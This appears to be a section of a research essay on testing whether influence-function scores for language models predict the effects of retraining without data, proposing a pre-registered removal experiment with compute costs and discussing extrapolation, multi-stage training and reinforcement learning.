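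Bae and colleagues proposed the PBRF as an alternative "gold standard" that one can compute without altering how the network was trained. In the same experiments, stronger damping reduced both the solver error and the linearization error but widened the proximity gap. A researcher could thus improve a method's agreement with the PBRF just by increasing the damping, even though this moves the PBRF further from retraining. With extreme damping, the parameters hardly move, and the formula predicts that tiny movement almost perfectly. The PBRF is a good test of the computation, but it can't support any of the other claims by itself.

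In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the distributions of models trained with and without the data. They note that the LDS already tests predictions of the mean, and they extend it to other statistics, such as the variance. This takes many runs. If the measurements are roughly normal, a variance estimated from $n$ runs has a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$, which is 71 percent for five runs and 10 percent for 201. A more serious objection is that researchers can dismiss any bad result as noise unless they also measure the noise.

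Roger asked for specific predictions about the effects of removing data, checked by retraining, and was most interested in how language models behave outside their training distribution. Similar wording helps little in making such predictions, so a correct one would be informative. However, a person usually interprets the scores to make the prediction. Someone who reads the top documents, forms a theory and predicts correctly may have succeeded because of the theory rather than the scores. One control would be to give other forecasters documents selected by BM25 or at random and see whether they predict the results equally well. Another is to calculate the predictions directly from the influence formula, without human interpretation.

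### Fixing the test in advance

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) report a carefully controlled retraining experiment. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens, using eight seeds and four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 text sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new sequence contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented one, or random characters. In the fourth condition, they changed nothing. They confirmed on two machines that models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step.

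Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better than the models that had seen the other one, by 0.039 nats (the unit of loss) for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected no difference for either. The smallest effects they could reliably have detected at that point were 0.025 nats for the invented person and 0.079 for the real one. The effect for the invented person had therefore most likely faded, because the test would probably have detected one as large as the original. For the real person, the test could have missed an effect of the original size.

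The researchers fixed the main measure and comparison before training any models, but afterwards changed how they interpreted the comparison. They registered it as a comparison between true and false text, then reframed it as one between a person who appears in the corpus and one who does not. The two passages differed in both ways, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Researchers who test influence functions should publish their planned measurements, and what each result would mean, before running the experiment.

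Speck and Shepard did not compute influence scores. A decisive test would add the scores to this kind of experiment and remove groups of documents instead of one passage:

1. Choose five behaviours, such as recalling a type of fact, following a grammatical rule and doing two-step arithmetic. Include at least one that the training text doesn't resemble, such as answering in French about facts that the corpus states only in English. Write one set of prompts for computing the scores and a differently worded set for measuring the results.
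2. Train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, using five seeds. Compute influence scores from all five models and average them.
3. For each behaviour, select four sets of documents to remove, each with 200 million tokens, or 1 percent of the corpus. Choose one set by influence, one by BM25, one by gradient similarity and one at random, matching the random documents to the others in length and source.
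4. Publish the sets, the predicted effect of removing each one on all five behaviours, the planned analysis and the smallest effect that the experiment could detect.
5. Retrain without each set, using the same five seeds and keeping the remaining documents in their original order.
6. Repeat everything with models of 100 million and 300 million parameters, and run these first.

Each seed needs one model trained on all the data and 20 models that are each trained without one of the sets, so the full design has $(1 + 5 \times 4) \times 5 = 105$ runs at each size.

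Summed EK-FAC scores can misstate the size of effects by a large factor, so the researchers could use the smaller models to fit one scaling factor per method and publish these factors before training the larger models. The scaling would also turn BM25 and gradient similarity scores into numerical predictions, so the researchers could test all three methods in the same way.

Measuring how removing each set of documents affects every behaviour gives 100 results to compare with the predictions. For example, removing the documents chosen for arithmetic should make the model worse at arithmetic but have little effect on its grammar.

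| Claim | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| The scores match their target | Predictions agree with the PBRF for the same sets, in size as well as order | Large errors remain with smaller sets and a more accurate solver |
| The target matches retraining | The PBRF agrees with the average retrained models across sets and behaviours | Little agreement, even though the seeds agree closely with one another |
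| High scores identify causes | Removing the influence set harms its own behaviour more than random removal does, and more than it harms the others | No more harm than random removal, on behaviours that another method's set does harm |
| Acting on the scores beats methods that need less compute | The influence set does more harm than both the BM25 and gradient similarity sets | Either alternative does as much harm |

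Five seeds are enough only for fairly large effects. A paired test with five seeds has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the paired differences. Eight seeds would lower that to about 1.2 times, but would require 63 more runs. The number of behaviours on which influence functions beat BM25 provides a second check, but four wins out of five would be weak evidence. If the two methods were equally good, influence functions would still win on at least four behaviours 19 percent of the time, and on all five about 3 percent of the time.

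Removing data also tests only one use of the scores. A developer who plans to rewrite examples would need a separate set of runs, because a different selection method may work better for rewriting.

### What the experiment would cost

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one run of the 1-billion-parameter model needs

$$6 \times 10^{9} \times (2 \times 10^{10}) = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$$

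operations. A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours. The 105 runs would take about 8,750 GPU-hours. At the rate of $2.50 an hour that Goodfire's figures imply, that is about $22,000.

Scoring with all five models adds only roughly 420 GPU-hours, because computing a gradient for every document takes about as much compute as training on the corpus once. The same gradients can be reused for all five behaviours and for gradient similarity. Computing the PBRF means optimising each trained model a little further for each set, which might add several hundred more GPU-hours.

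A run on the smaller models takes 0.8 GPU-hours at 100 million parameters and 7.5 at 300 million, if the number of tokens shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters. All 210 runs at these two sizes would take about 875 GPU-hours, a tenth of what the large runs need. Researchers could therefore use more seeds with these models and test groups of several sizes.

The whole design would take a little over 10,000 GPU-hours, which a university group could plausibly obtain. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours in total, with one seed per model, and Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 for training alone.

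### Extrapolating to larger models

The same design is impractical for the largest models. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 10,000 times as much compute per run, so the 105 runs would occupy 10,000 GPUs for a year. Researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models or test only fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 42 GPU-hours, half as many as one pre-training run in the proposed design. Researchers could use invented facts, as Yu and colleagues did. But fine-tuning is an easier case for influence functions, so a good result would support using the scores on fine-tuning data without showing whether they work for pre-training. A clear failure would be more informative, because a method that failed on fine-tuning would probably fail on pre-training too.

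Extrapolation from small models depends partly on whether data affects small and large models in the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four from methods that select training data. Across these datasets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much compute to train. On some tasks, this held even when the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were less reliable, and their losses correlated poorly with those of the large models on two question-answering tests.

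This is encouraging, but the change is much coarser than the one in the proposed experiment. Replacing Wikipedia with another source alters the entire training set, and its effect could be similar across model sizes even if the 1 percent of a corpus that matters most for one behaviour differed between them.

Extrapolation also depends on whether the attribution method stays equally accurate as models grow. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this for TRAK on image networks. Scores computed from ImageNet models a thousand times smaller predicted the largest model's outputs almost as well as scores computed from the largest model itself (LDS of 0.19 versus 0.21). Both numbers are low, so the result may partly mean that TRAK was similarly poor at every size. If scores from a small model are nearly as good, there is also less reason to compute influence functions on the large one.

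Grosse and colleagues argued that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. If they are right, small models are also a poor guide to queries about abstract generalisation, for which a large model's scores would be most interesting.

The best justification for extrapolating to larger models would be a record of successful extrapolation. Researchers could use results at 100 and 300 million parameters to publish a forecast of each method's accuracy at 1 billion, then check it. They should also remove the same documents from the training data at every size and see whether the effects agree. If the forecast proved correct, extrapolating to 3 or 10 billion parameters would be reasonable. Extrapolating to 100 billion would still be risky, because that is a hundredfold increase and the experiments would have covered only a tenfold range.

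### Weak sources, several stages and reinforcement learning

The design works best for behaviours that depend on a limited set of documents. A general habit, such as a polite tone, might come from 10 million passages that each contribute a little. The corpus has about 39 million passages of 512 tokens, and each removal set contains about 390,000. Even a perfect method could remove only 4 percent of those 10 million passages, while random selection would remove 1 percent. Every method would look about equally ineffective, so the experiment would not show whether the scores were right.

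Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing properties that a filter could isolate and that plausibly depend on specific examples. They acknowledge that a model may instead learn a property by combining many examples. Yu and colleagues found that spreading each fact over more documents affected recall more than adding more facts to the dataset did, so the number of sources seems to matter more than the amount of other material. For behaviours learned from many examples, a better test might be to reduce the weight of a whole category of text and check whether the summed scores predict the result.

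Training in several stages also complicates the experiment, because a model pre-trained without some documents may behave differently at first, then recover during fine-tuning. One could test this by giving all 105 models the same fine-tuning, which would add only about 44 GPU-hours if each trained on 100 million tokens. Computing the influence scores is harder, because influence functions can't separate the stages. And if developers write the fine-tuning data in response to the model's mistakes, a different pre-trained model would also have led to different fine-tuning data.

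In reinforcement learning, experimenters must also choose whether to replay the recorded data or let the altered model collect new data. Rege found a problem where the two methods give opposite answers. In it, the learner tries the worse of two options and receives no reward, which pushes it towards the better one. Replaying the recorded data with less weight on that experience improves the final model. If the altered learner collects new data instead, it takes longer to find the better option and ends up worse.

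Rege proves that replaying old data can't in general reveal the effect of collecting new data, even if one knows how the learner would respond to every possible record. The exception is when the learner affects later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. One can then reweight the recorded data to reflect the altered learner's choices, provided the original learner had some chance of making them. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts with a fixed reward model appears to meet these conditions, but it wouldn't if people kept updating the reward model in response to the learner's new replies.

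The difference between replaying recorded data and collecting it again may often be small. Rege shows that it shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner doesn't become nearly certain of its choices. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived an influence estimate with separate terms for the effect on later training steps and the effect on later data. They tested it on two simulated robots by retraining without some of the data and letting the robots collect new experience. For one robot, the LDS was 0.191 without the data-collection term and 0.192 with it. For the other, it was 0.218 either way. TracIn's LDS was only 0.055 and 0.138.

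These tests covered only two consecutive rounds of training, so an altered robot had little opportunity to collect different data and learn from it. Liu and colleagues say that the data-collection effect need not be small in other settings. A reinforcement-learning version of the proposed experiment would have to let every retrained model collect its own data throughout training, and its budget would have to cover generating that data.
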